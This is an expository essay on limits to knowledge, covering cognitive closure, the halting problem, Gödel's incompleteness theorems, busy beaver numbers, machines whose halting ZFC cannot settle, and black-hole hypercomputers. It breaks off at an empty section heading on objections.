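# Formal limits on knowledge and limits specific to human cognition

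## Kinds of limit on knowledge and whom they bind

Logicians, physicists and philosophers mean different things by a "limit" on knowledge. A theorem or a law of physics puts some answers out of reach for every knower, meaning anything that can come to know things, whether a person, a community of scientists or a machine. Other answers may be out of reach only for humans, because human minds are slow and small and have a particular structure.

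Some limits on knowledge apply to anything that works by following a procedure, while others may apply only to humans. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running, though the answer is easy for many programs. His proof doesn't depend on human weakness, and the result covers every procedure, however fast it runs. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that humans can never explain how consciousness arises from the brain. His argument rests on how humans form concepts, so even if it is sound, a mind of another type might find the explanation easy.

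### Proofs, algorithms and machines

Stating results like Turing's exactly requires a few definitions from logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms together with rules of inference that generate new theorems. Axioms are statements the system accepts without proof. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a theorem is the last line of some proof. Because every step has to fit a rule, a machine can check any proof without understanding it. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns against confusing this kind of check, which a formal system of arithmetic has, with a mechanical test for whether a statement is a theorem, which it usually lacks.

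Most mathematicians treat ZFC, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for set theory together with the axiom of choice, as the foundation of mathematics. Its axioms describe sets, which are collections of objects. One axiom makes two sets identical if they have the same members, and another provides an infinite set. The axiom of choice guarantees that one can select a member from each set in any family of non-empty sets, even when the family is infinite and no rule for selecting exists. Nearly all of mathematics follows from ZFC, but some mathematical statements cannot be settled within it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements independent of its axioms, meaning that they can be neither proved nor refuted from them.

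An algorithm is a procedure that a person could carry out by rote, in definite steps, with no ingenuity. Turing wanted to prove that no algorithm exists for certain problems, so he made the idea precise by defining the Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the original definition, in which the machine has a finite number of internal states and scans an endless tape one square at a time. For each state and scanned symbol, a finite table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

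For example, suppose the tape holds a row of strokes, representing a number, and the machine starts on the leftmost stroke. Its table has two entries. If the machine reads a stroke, it moves right. If it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and stops. This machine adds one to the number. If the second entry instead made it move right on a blank, it would never stop. This is easy to see with two entries, but tables can be long, and every program in every ordinary programming language is equivalent to some such table.

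Mathematicians call an infinite family of yes-or-no questions undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. One question on its own can't be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

### Four kinds of limit and a test to separate them

A formal limit is a bound on what anyone can prove, compute or compress, and it follows from a theorem. Undecidability is one example. A formal limit applies to every knower that meets the theorem's conditions. Turing's theorem is about algorithms, so it would not apply to a knower that could do what no Turing machine can.

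A physical limit follows from the laws of physics and holds for every knower inside the universe, if those laws are right. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give the example of the edge of the visible universe. We can't observe anything beyond it from where we are, and an extraterrestrial in our place couldn't either, whatever its senses or intellect. They also give the example of events without a determining cause, which even a perfect, god-like mind could not predict with certainty.

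A resource limit applies when a finite procedure would answer a question but needs more time, memory or energy than the knower has. One example is the question of whether White can force a win at chess. The game has finitely many positions, so a program that worked through them all would eventually finish, but there are far too many to do this in practice.

The last kind, human limits, arises from the memory, speed, lifespan or concepts of human minds. Many are ordinary. In his later essay *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn lists sentences with too many embedded clauses to follow, arguments with too many steps, and our inability to attend to everything at once. The explanation he finds most promising is that brains use energy, and evolution doesn't favor abilities that use it without bringing a benefit. On that account, the limits are contingent facts about organisms rather than requirements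 of logic.

One can tell which kind of limit applies by imagining a faster, larger or differently built mind in the human's place and asking whether the limit remains. A sentence too long for a human to follow is no problem for a mind with more working memory. A faster mind can analyse chess further than a human can, but may still run out of time and energy long before it has worked through the whole game. The edge of the visible universe limits every such mind, and Turing's theorem limits every one that works by algorithm. A case of special interest is a superhuman AI, meaning a machine that exceeds the best humans at all intellectual work but obeys the laws of physics.

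Changes to a mind's speed, size and structure are distinct and can give different results. McGinn's case for a human limit on understanding consciousness depends on this distinction.

### Cognitive closure

McGinn uses the term "cognitive closure" for a limit that depends on the type of mind. A type of mind is closed to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead it to grasp that property, and closed to a theory if they could never lead it to understand the theory. A monkey may be able to conceive of properties that a rat cannot, and a human may be able to conceive of properties that a monkey cannot, such as being an electron. Closure does not make a property any less real, just as ultraviolet light existed before anyone could detect it.

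A closed mind can still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a mind like the one the philosopher David Hume thought we have, in which every idea is a copy of a sense impression. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. It might well observe that the pressure of a gas at constant volume rises as the gas warms, but it would never understand why, even though nothing about gases is miraculous.

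McGinn argues that humans are in this position over consciousness. He holds that some natural property of the brain must account for experience, since the alternative is a miracle. We can look for this property by introspection or perception. Introspection acquaints us with experiences but not with how they depend on the brain. Perception shows us the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property seems to be the right sort of thing to explain experience. That leaves inference, which is how physicists arrived at atoms and fields. McGinn replies that we only ever need more physical concepts to explain physical data, so inference from what we see in brains will never lead us to the property either. His argument depends most on this last step, which is also the easiest to doubt because it is a prediction about every concept that future science might introduce.

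McGinn leaves open how far the closure extends. A problem is relatively closed if some types of mind could solve it and others couldn't, as we can do elementary arithmetic and armadillos can't. It is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. If all concepts ultimately depend on perception or introspection, the problem of consciousness is absolutely closed. But a mind might solve it if it could form concepts of brains and experiences without relying on perception or introspection, as we seem to form concepts of numbers. McGinn says he would not be surprised if the closure turned out to be absolute. He is more confident that our descendants would need a different way of forming concepts, not just greater general intelligence, to have a chance of solving the problem.

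Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn conflates two conditions: being unable to produce a true theory of something, which they call representational closure, and having the true theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively, which they call psychological closure. Either condition can occur without the other. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy is easy to grasp but false, while quantum mechanics gives extremely accurate predictions, yet physicists still complain that nobody understands it. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis 2020) calls the second condition "imaginative" closure and uses the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many faces, edges and corners it has, but it is doubtful whether any of them can picture one.

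Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn treats our bafflement as evidence that the theory is out of reach, when it shows at most that we wouldn't find the theory intuitive. This seems right about part of his case, since he does invite readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and takes their failure as a sign that the theory is beyond us. The objection applies less clearly to his claim that inference from physical data yields only physical concepts, because that claim is about what theories we can form. Vlerick and Boudry say they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

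Philosophers also dispute whether the comparison with animals proves anything. Daniel Dennett held that it fails because humans have language. Some possible short, grammatical book best states the solution to the problem of consciousness, and if we can in principle understand every English sentence, we can understand that book. Uriah Kriegel argued similarly that anyone who understands a question already understands its possible answers. In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, Demircioglu (2016) replies that some of what animals cannot grasp has nothing to do with whether they can understand questions, and that an analogy drawn from those cases still holds. Demircioglu claims only that the analogy makes it plausible that human closure is possible, not that it identifies anything to which we are closed.

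Arguments about the limits of human knowledge should consider people working together and with tools, not a lone brain. Boudry and colleagues point out that no scientist could model the climate without mathematics and computers, but scientists have both. Probably no one person understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the physicists involved understand it collectively. Boudry and colleagues also imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago and report that humans, being adapted to slow travel and weak gravity, will never understand curved space-time. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has barely changed since. If inquiry does slow down, they expect it to do so gradually, with each step harder than the last, rather than stop abruptly.

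They also demand that anyone who alleges a permanent mystery show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to a solution. Nobody could meet that standard, so failing to meet it shows little about whether a mystery is permanent. But their examples do change the replacement test, which should compare a superhuman AI with a civilisation that has libraries, telescopes and computers. Those tools remove some apparent human limits without any AI.

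### Three errors

Confusing these limits leads to mistakes about what a more capable mind could do. One mistake is to assume that a formal limit takes effect near human level. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's theorem with chaos, the exponential growth of small errors in some systems, to argue that no algorithmic agent can work out in general how far ahead its own predictions hold. Ganguly suggests that this may help to explain "why long-horizon reasoning and self-verification inevitably degrade", but calls the application to language models illustrative, not empirical. That caution is needed because Gödel's theorem does not imply that reasoning fails after a hundred steps rather than a billion. Human mathematicians manage very long arguments, even though their formal proofs fall under the same theorem.

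The same mistake is possible without any theorem. McGinn, in *Limits of Intelligence*, argues that reality contains only so much to find out, that intelligence therefore has an upper limit, and that humans are perhaps nine tenths of the way there. The first two claims could be true and the third badly wrong, because the limit could be far above us. Heninger and Johnson (2023) are more careful in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They note that humans can be near the best possible performance on a task because it is easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do badly. They look for tasks of the second kind, and grant that many others leave room to do much better than humans. A mind can be far from omniscient and still far ahead of humans, however, and a reader replying on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper's title and opening concern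 two different claims.

The opposite mistake is to take a human limit for a law of nature. Auguste Comte, a French philosopher, asserted in 1835 that people would never find out what the stars are made of. Rebecca Charbonneau's newsletter article for the American Institute of Physics, *Scenes from the making of astrophysics, part 1* (2026), recounts how Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed in the late 1850s that dark lines in sunlight match the bright lines that particular elements emit in the laboratory. Comte's limit came from the lack of a method, not from nature or the human mind.

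Consciousness is a harder case. In an 1872 lecture, the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond argued that nobody could ever explain it from the motions of atoms. Even a mind that knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain, he said, would find only matter in motion there. On his view the limit lies in the nature of things. McGinn thinks such appearances mislead us: "We confuse our own cognitive limitations with objective eeriness." Du Bois-Reymond could still be right. But the mind he imagined had unlimited data and calculating power, and still thought about matter in the terms of nineteenth-century mechanics. McGinn thinks only a different kind of mind might make a difference, and du Bois-Reymond did not imagine one.

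Du Bois-Reymond took that mind from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It is also the best illustration of a third error, the assumption that enough intelligence removes every limit. In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), Laplace described an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the situation of every body at one instant, and can analyse all these data. For it, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and that the only difference between the two is our ignorance. On this view, all uncertainty about the future is a human limit. Heninger and Johnson cite the passage as the most famous statement of an idea behind the belief that a superintelligence could do practically anything. The idea is that if the world is that predictable, a clever enough agent can exploit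 the regularity everywhere.

Laplace wrote that the human mind, for all its success in astronomy, would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intellect. A superhuman AI would remain so too, because its instruments would have finite precision and its memory a finite size, and no amount of thinking recovers a measurement that nobody could make. Even complete data would not be enough. For the two-entry table and its row of strokes, the starting position and the rule for every later step are known exactly. The same is true of every other program, yet no algorithm can tell, for all of them, which ones will stop.

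## Busy beaver numbers and the halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops when it runs on that input. Turing's proof that no algorithm can solve this problem starts by supposing that some algorithm, H, always gives the correct answer. A programmer could then use H to write a program, D, that takes the text of any program P as input. D uses H to determine whether P halts when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H returns "yes" and stops if H returns "no".

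When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that D halts, and stops if H outputs that D doesn't halt. H is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because it can be pictured as a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, where each entry records whether that program halts on that text. The diagonal contains the entries for programs run on their own text. Given any program's text, D does the opposite of what that program does on it, so D differs from every row at the diagonal and can't match any of them.

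The proof assumes only that H is an algorithm, always gives an answer and is always right. It would not apply to a hypercomputer, a hypothetical machine that computes something no Turing machine can. An algorithm that may answer "don't know" can still be right about many programs. Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will run forever.

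### From halting to a sequence of numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced a game based on the halting problem. Every Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, starts on a blank tape (all 0s). Some halt and others run forever. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

BB(n) exists for every n because there are only finitely many n-state machines. A table for n states has 2n entries. Each entry either stops the machine or contains one of 4n instructions (two symbols to write, two directions to move, n states to enter), so there are (4n + 1)^(2n) possible tables. If a one-state machine's entry for 0 stops the machine, it halts on its first step. Otherwise the machine moves to another 0, follows the same entry again and never stops, so BB(1) = 1.

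Suppose an algorithm could compute BB(n) for every n. To decide whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape, one could compute BB(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt, because no halting machine of that size runs longer. This would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, and so for every input, since a machine can begin by writing its own input on the tape. Because no algorithm can solve the halting problem, none can compute BB. An upper bound on BB(n) would work just as well, so no algorithm can compute one for every n either. Scott Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* states that BB grows faster than any computable sequence of whole numbers.

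### Gödel's two theorems

In 1931, Gödel proved the first of his two incompleteness theorems, that some statements are independent of a system's axioms. Both theorems apply to any formal system that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), has axioms that a machine can list, and contains enough arithmetic to reproduce any finite computation as a proof. The second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, though the usual proof requires the system to contain slightly more arithmetic.

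A machine must be able to list the axioms, but there can be infinitely many of them, as in ZFC, although Wolchover (2026) describes them as a finite set in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*. All three conditions are necessary. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it leaves none unsettled. Taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom would give a complete system, but no machine could list its axioms. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is too weak to describe computation, and it has a complete set of axioms.

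Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from the halting problem. One can code tapes and steps as numbers, so "this machine halts" is a statement of arithmetic. Suppose a formal system F settled every such statement and was always right. A computer could then search F's proofs in order until it found one showing whether a given machine halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so a formal system that is always right must leave at least one such statement unsettled.

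The website defuse.ca explains how to build such a machine. The machine, M, takes a program X as input and searches all the proofs in F for one showing that X never halts when given its own text. If M finds one, it halts. When M is given its own text, it therefore searches for a proof that its current run never ends. If F contained such a proof, M would find it and halt. F could then reproduce the finite run step by step and prove that M does halt, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, M searches forever and F can't prove that it does.

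This argument is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F can prove the statement "if F is consistent, M never halts on its own text". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that M never halts on its own text, which a consistent F can't do. A consistent F therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of the first theorem leaves a gap, because F might prove the false statement that M halts without contradicting itself. J. Barkley Rosser closed this gap in 1936. In terms of machines, his method replaces M with a program that looks for a proof either way and does the opposite of whatever it finds first. If F is consistent, it can prove neither that this program halts on its own text nor that it doesn't. The physicist Roger Penrose and others have drawn conclusions about human minds from these theorems, but the theorems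 are about formal systems.

### The proof of BB(5)

The first four busy beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the prospects for finding the fourth "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of its value twenty years later, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove that BB(5) = 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after that many steps, but nobody knew whether another ran longer before halting.

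*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration called bbchallenge determined this value. Tristan Stérin founded it in 2022, and hundreds of people took part, most of them without academic posts. In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

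There are 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables for five states, but most are redundant. The proof starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, then branches into every way of filling in that entry. This treats machines that differ only in entries they never use or in the names of their states as one machine, which leaves 181,385,789 to consider.

The collaborators wrote programs called deciders, which try to determine whether a machine halts but may end without an answer. Machines that halt are easy to identify, because a computer can run 47 million steps quickly. For the others, a decider has to prove that they never halt. Some repeat themselves in an obvious way. For most of the rest, the decider looks for a set of configurations, each consisting of the tape's contents and the machine's position and state. The set must include the starting configuration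 and no halting one, and every step from a configuration in the set must lead to a configuration in the set. A machine that starts in such a set can never leave it, so it never halts. For example, a machine might halt only if it reads a 1 in its third state. Showing that it always reads a 0 in that state is enough to prove that it runs forever, even if the rest of the tape is unknown.

The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. Most of these were among the 43 five-state machines left unsolved by a program that Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published in 2003. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, too many for any computer to run one at a time, before it settles into an infinite loop. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, proved that Skelet #17 never halts, and reported that the collaborators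 generally agreed that it and Skelet #1 were the hardest. The Coq version of the proof for Skelet #17 is almost 7,000 lines long.

Brady's proof for four states ended with him examining printouts of the remaining machines and becoming satisfied that none would stop. Readers of the BB(5) proof have to take much less on trust. If they trust Coq, they need to check only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. A second check came in July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the collaboration's monthly bulletin. Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate the proof into Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs, except for the parts on Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. The last of these parts followed on 25 July.

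### BB(6) and Antihydra

Nobody knows BB(6), but it is enormous. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below it. The next number is a tower whose height is 10↑↑8, and the full bound is a tower whose height is that number. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation. Knowing BB(6) would therefore mean knowing which six-state machine runs longest before halting and having a proof that it does, perhaps with a formula for the number of steps, but not having the digits.

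The main obstacle to finding the sixth busy beaver number is deciding whether certain machines halt, not the size of the number. In June 2024 mxdys found a six-state machine, now called Antihydra, whose behaviour reduces to a simple rule that replaces a whole number x with 3x/2 if x is even and (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. Starting from 8, the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the terms so far include more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

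Antihydra almost certainly never halts. Its score goes up by 2 for each even number in the sequence and down by 1 for each odd one, and the machine halts if the score falls below zero. Suppose each number were even or odd at random, like a coin toss, and let p be the chance that the score ever drops one below its present level. Half the time it drops at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to drop a level three times. So p = 1/2 + p³/2, and the relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. People have computed the sequence far enough for the score to pass a billion. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at about 0.618 to the power 1,073,720,885, which is a decimal point followed by more than 224 million zeros before the first nonzero digit.

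But the sequence isn't random, and nobody knows how to prove that it will keep behaving as if it were. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem which says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace an odd number x with 3x + 1. Anyone who proves the value of BB(6) must also determine whether Antihydra halts.

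BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists more than a dozen six-state machines besides Antihydra whose halting depends on unsolved problems thought to be hard. The same kind of probability estimate suggests that some of them do halt, and gives one a 2/5 chance of halting. But Blanchard and colleagues mention that a bad probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine halts when there is a proof that it doesn't.

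Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke about Radó's and Brady's predictions, that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). When they wrote, some 1,200 of the about 33 billion six-state machines that a complete proof has to cover were unsolved. The count was 999 at the end of August 2026, according to that month's *TMBR* (BusyBeaverWiki, 2026). By the end of September it was 797, and the September *TMBR* (BusyBeaverWiki, 2026) attributes much of the faster progress to AI solvers. Most of the machines solved since the prediction were probably easier than Antihydra, so the falling count is weak evidence about when, or whether, someone will solve the last one.

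### A machine whose fate ZFC cannot settle

One can also build machines around known problems. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can test the even numbers in turn and halt if it finds a counterexample. Google DeepMind published a 21-state version in October 2026, so a proof of the value of BB(21) would also settle Goldbach's conjecture. James Randels described a similar machine for Fermat's Last Theorem in a 1965 dissertation. Nobody knew whether it would halt until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994, which implies that the machine runs forever.

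The same method works for the consistency of ZFC. A machine lists every possible proof from the axioms of ZFC and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Such a proof would also establish ZFC's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Suppose this machine has N states. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove the value of BB(N). If it proved that BB(N) was some number b, it could also prove that the machine hadn't halted after b steps, because running the machine for b steps is a finite computation. ZFC could then prove that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. But if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. ZFC also can't prove the value of BB(n) for any n larger than N, because one can add unused states to the machine.

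Researchers have tried to find how small N can be. Yedidia (2015), in *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory*, needed 340,943 states, and Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, reduced this to 7,910. The 2016 machine depends on a result that the logician Harvey Friedman announced without publishing a proof, whereas later machines search for contradictions directly. The table takes its records after 2015 from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* and omits some intermediate steps.

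| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 340,943 | 2015 | Yedidia |
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 549 | July 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
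| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

On 5 September 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, asked AI companies to spend heavily on shrinking the machine. The user gave the record as 549 states, apparently not knowing of Wade's 432-state machine. Within seven weeks the record was 215. Part of the reduction came from simpler axioms. Glazer's machine looks for a contradiction in a different theory, which is consistent exactly when ZFC is. theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that it seems to need only one axiom schema, a single template that generates infinitely many axioms. Computer-checked proofs accompany the last three machines in the table.

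ZFC can prove the value of BB(5), and the smallest n for which it can't prove the value of BB(n) is between 6 and 215. The upper bound mostly reflects how small people and AI systems have managed to make one kind of machine, and the true threshold may be far lower. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZFC can't prove the value of BB(20).

### Stronger axioms

A stronger system can prove things about these machines that ZFC can't. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, gave a computer-checked proof that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent, using a version of the theory behind Lean and the principle that every statement is either true or false. Gödel showed that ZFC is consistent if ZF is, so the 215-state machine never halts. This conclusion is only convincing to someone who trusts Lean's theory, which is stronger than ZFC in this respect and can't prove its own consistency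 either.

Each stronger system has its own machine. In February 2026, Matthew House built a 493-state machine for ZFC plus an axiom asserting that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. This extended system proves that ZFC is consistent, but if it is itself consistent, it can't prove that the machine runs forever.

Systems weaker than ZFC also have such machines. On 16 November 2026, a member of bbchallenge used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations is an alternative set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. According to the collaboration's bulletin, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), GPT-6 Astra came up with the idea for a new proof relating New Foundations to a variant of the theory. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then wrote the proof in Lean. This machine doesn't lower the record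 for ZFC, because ZFC can prove New Foundations consistent and so can prove that the machine never halts.

If a machine can list the axioms of a sound formal system, meaning one that proves only true statements, the system can prove the values of only finitely many busy beaver numbers. Suppose it could prove infinitely many of these values. Then for any n, a computer could search the system's proofs until it found the value of BB(m) for some m at least as large as n. Because BB never decreases as states are added, that value would be an upper limit on BB(n). A computer could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

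For any single n, however, some true axiom settles BB(n), such as the statement of its value. Such an axiom would also be very powerful. BusyBeaverWiki, crediting Aaronson and Oscar Cunningham, explains that adding the true value of BB(215) to Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, would let one prove that ZFC is consistent. The hard part is finding a reason to believe a new axiom, which is a large part of what set theorists argue about.

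### What a superhuman AI could still find out

Turing's theorem implies that no single method can find BB(n) for every n, but it leaves open the possibility of finding BB(6) and then BB(7) with separate proofs. A superhuman AI could not have a general method either, but it might know several more values than humans do.

People often miss this distinction. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026), a Ukrainian news article, treats the halting problem as a refutation of the technological singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will rapidly and far surpass human abilities. It claims that an AI can't guarantee that an arbitrary task has a solution without carrying out the whole computation. No algorithm can do so for every task, but people routinely do so for particular tasks. The proof for Skelet #1, for example, covers an infinite run that nobody could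 carry out. The article also cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other questions about what programs do, and infers that no AI could fully verify the safety of another. But the theorem only rules out a method that works on all programs, and leaves open whether someone can verify a given program, especially one designed to be verified.

The limit to finitely many values also applies to a superhuman AI, and changing its axioms would not necessarily remove the limit. Suppose the AI runs as an algorithm, with no outside source of information, and never makes a false claim about a busy beaver number. Running the algorithm would list every claim the AI will ever make, even if it keeps adopting new axioms. By the same argument as for a formal system, that list can contain only finitely many values of BB, though the argument does not show how many.

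ZFC may be unable to determine busy beaver values even for machines with few states. After the 2025 record for BB(6), Aaronson wondered about conjecturing that ZFC fails at 7, 8 or 9 states. In a comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, the mathematician Joshua Zelinsky asked why not conjecture this for BB(6) too. If ZFC does fail at BB(6), no search for proofs in ZFC could establish the value, and even a superhuman AI would need a new axiom and a good reason to believe it.

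## Whether a physical machine could compute more than a Turing machine

Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. To conclude that no physical machine can solve it either, one must also assume the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine can't. Nobody has proved this thesis, and if it is false, some physical machine might be able to solve the halting problem.

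### Two theses with similar names

The original Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in 1936, is that a Turing machine can compute anything a human clerk could calculate by rote, given unlimited time and paper. Such clerks were then called "computers". Turing later made the same comparison for electronic machines. His programmers' handbook, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, describes the machines as meant to do whatever a human operator could do while "working in a disciplined but unintelligent manner". There is no textual evidence that he also believed the wider thesis about all possible machines.

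The evidence for the original thesis is strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, logicians in the 1930s defined computability in several very different ways, and all the definitions covered the same functions. Nobody has found a counterexample since. But Turing's own argument relies partly on facts about humans, such as that a person writes one symbol at a time, whereas machines can write many at once.

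In 1980, Turing's former student Robin Gandy tried to extend the argument to machines. He considered machines made of discrete parts, with a lower limit on their size and an upper limit on how fast they can affect one another. In one step, each part can respond only to a limited number of neighbours. A finite table can describe all these responses, so a Turing machine can simulate the whole machine by working through its parts one by one. Working in parallel therefore makes such a machine faster but doesn't let it compute anything a Turing machine can't.

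Nayebi, in *Practical intractability* (2012), considers Gandy's principles general enough to rule out physical hypercomputers. Shagrir disagrees in *Effective computation by human and machine*, concluding that Gandy did not characterise finite machine computation in general. Gandy's result does not cover machines that depend on continuous quantities, or machines whose users receive an answer after infinitely many steps. Most proposed hypercomputers are one of these two types.

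The answer also depends on what counts as computing. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguishes a bold version of the thesis, which covers every physical process, from a modest one, which covers only processes that someone could use to compute.

Radioactive decay could produce a sequence that no Turing machine can, yet be of no use for computing. Suppose a detector records a 1 for each second in which an atom in a sample decays and a 0 for every other second. If the decays are truly random and the record goes on forever, then with probability one no Turing machine could produce the same sequence, because there are too many infinite sequences to match each with a program. The bold thesis, read strictly, is then false. But nobody could use the sample to find out whether a program halts, because the digits have no connection to any question the user chose.

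Piccinini's conditions for a usable process exclude this case. The user must be able to choose the input, read the output without error and repeat the process, and a rule fixed in advance must link input to output. The device must be possible to build and must not break down before it finishes. The modest thesis, which is the version that matters for limits on knowledge, is that a Turing machine can compute every function that such a process can.

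### A computer in orbit around a black hole

The best-known design for a hypercomputer uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which two clocks that take different paths between the same events can measure different amounts of time. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, trace the idea to Itamar Pitowsky and István Németi, who each proposed such a machine around 1987. Pitowsky imagined a mathematician who boards a satellite to find out whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, while students on the ground, and then their students, test one case after another. If the satellite accelerated enough, their endless work would take a finite time for the traveller, but the acceleration might have to grow without limit.

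Gravity can have the same effect without any acceleration. A Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, contains a path along which a clock would tick forever. Signals from every point on that path can reach a single event, and an observer can arrive at this event after a finite time by their own watch.

Etesi and Németi worked out a version for a rotating black hole in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*. The Kerr solution of Einstein's equations, which describes such a hole, has two horizons, at

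r = m ± √(m² − a²),

where m measures the hole's mass and a its rotation, both in units of length. The outer horizon is the familiar point of no return. The computer stays outside it in a stable circular orbit. The observer falls in with a carefully chosen angular momentum, misses the singularity, which is shaped like a ring, and reaches the inner horizon in finite time. Neither of them needs a rocket. A hole that doesn't rotate has no suitable path.

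As the observer approaches the inner horizon, light from outside arrives at an ever-increasing rate, so that the computer's whole infinite future comes into view. To test whether a program halts, the computer runs it and sends a signal only if the program halts. If the observer has received no signal on reaching the inner horizon, the program runs forever.

Etesi and Németi's example is a computer that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, as the 215-state machine does. If no signal arrived, the observer would know that ZFC is consistent. If one did arrive, the observer could work out from its timing which theorems the computer had just derived, and recheck them in case the signal was a stray flash. In the idealised solution, the observer can travel on to another region of space but can never report back to anyone outside the hole.

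### Objections to the black hole computer

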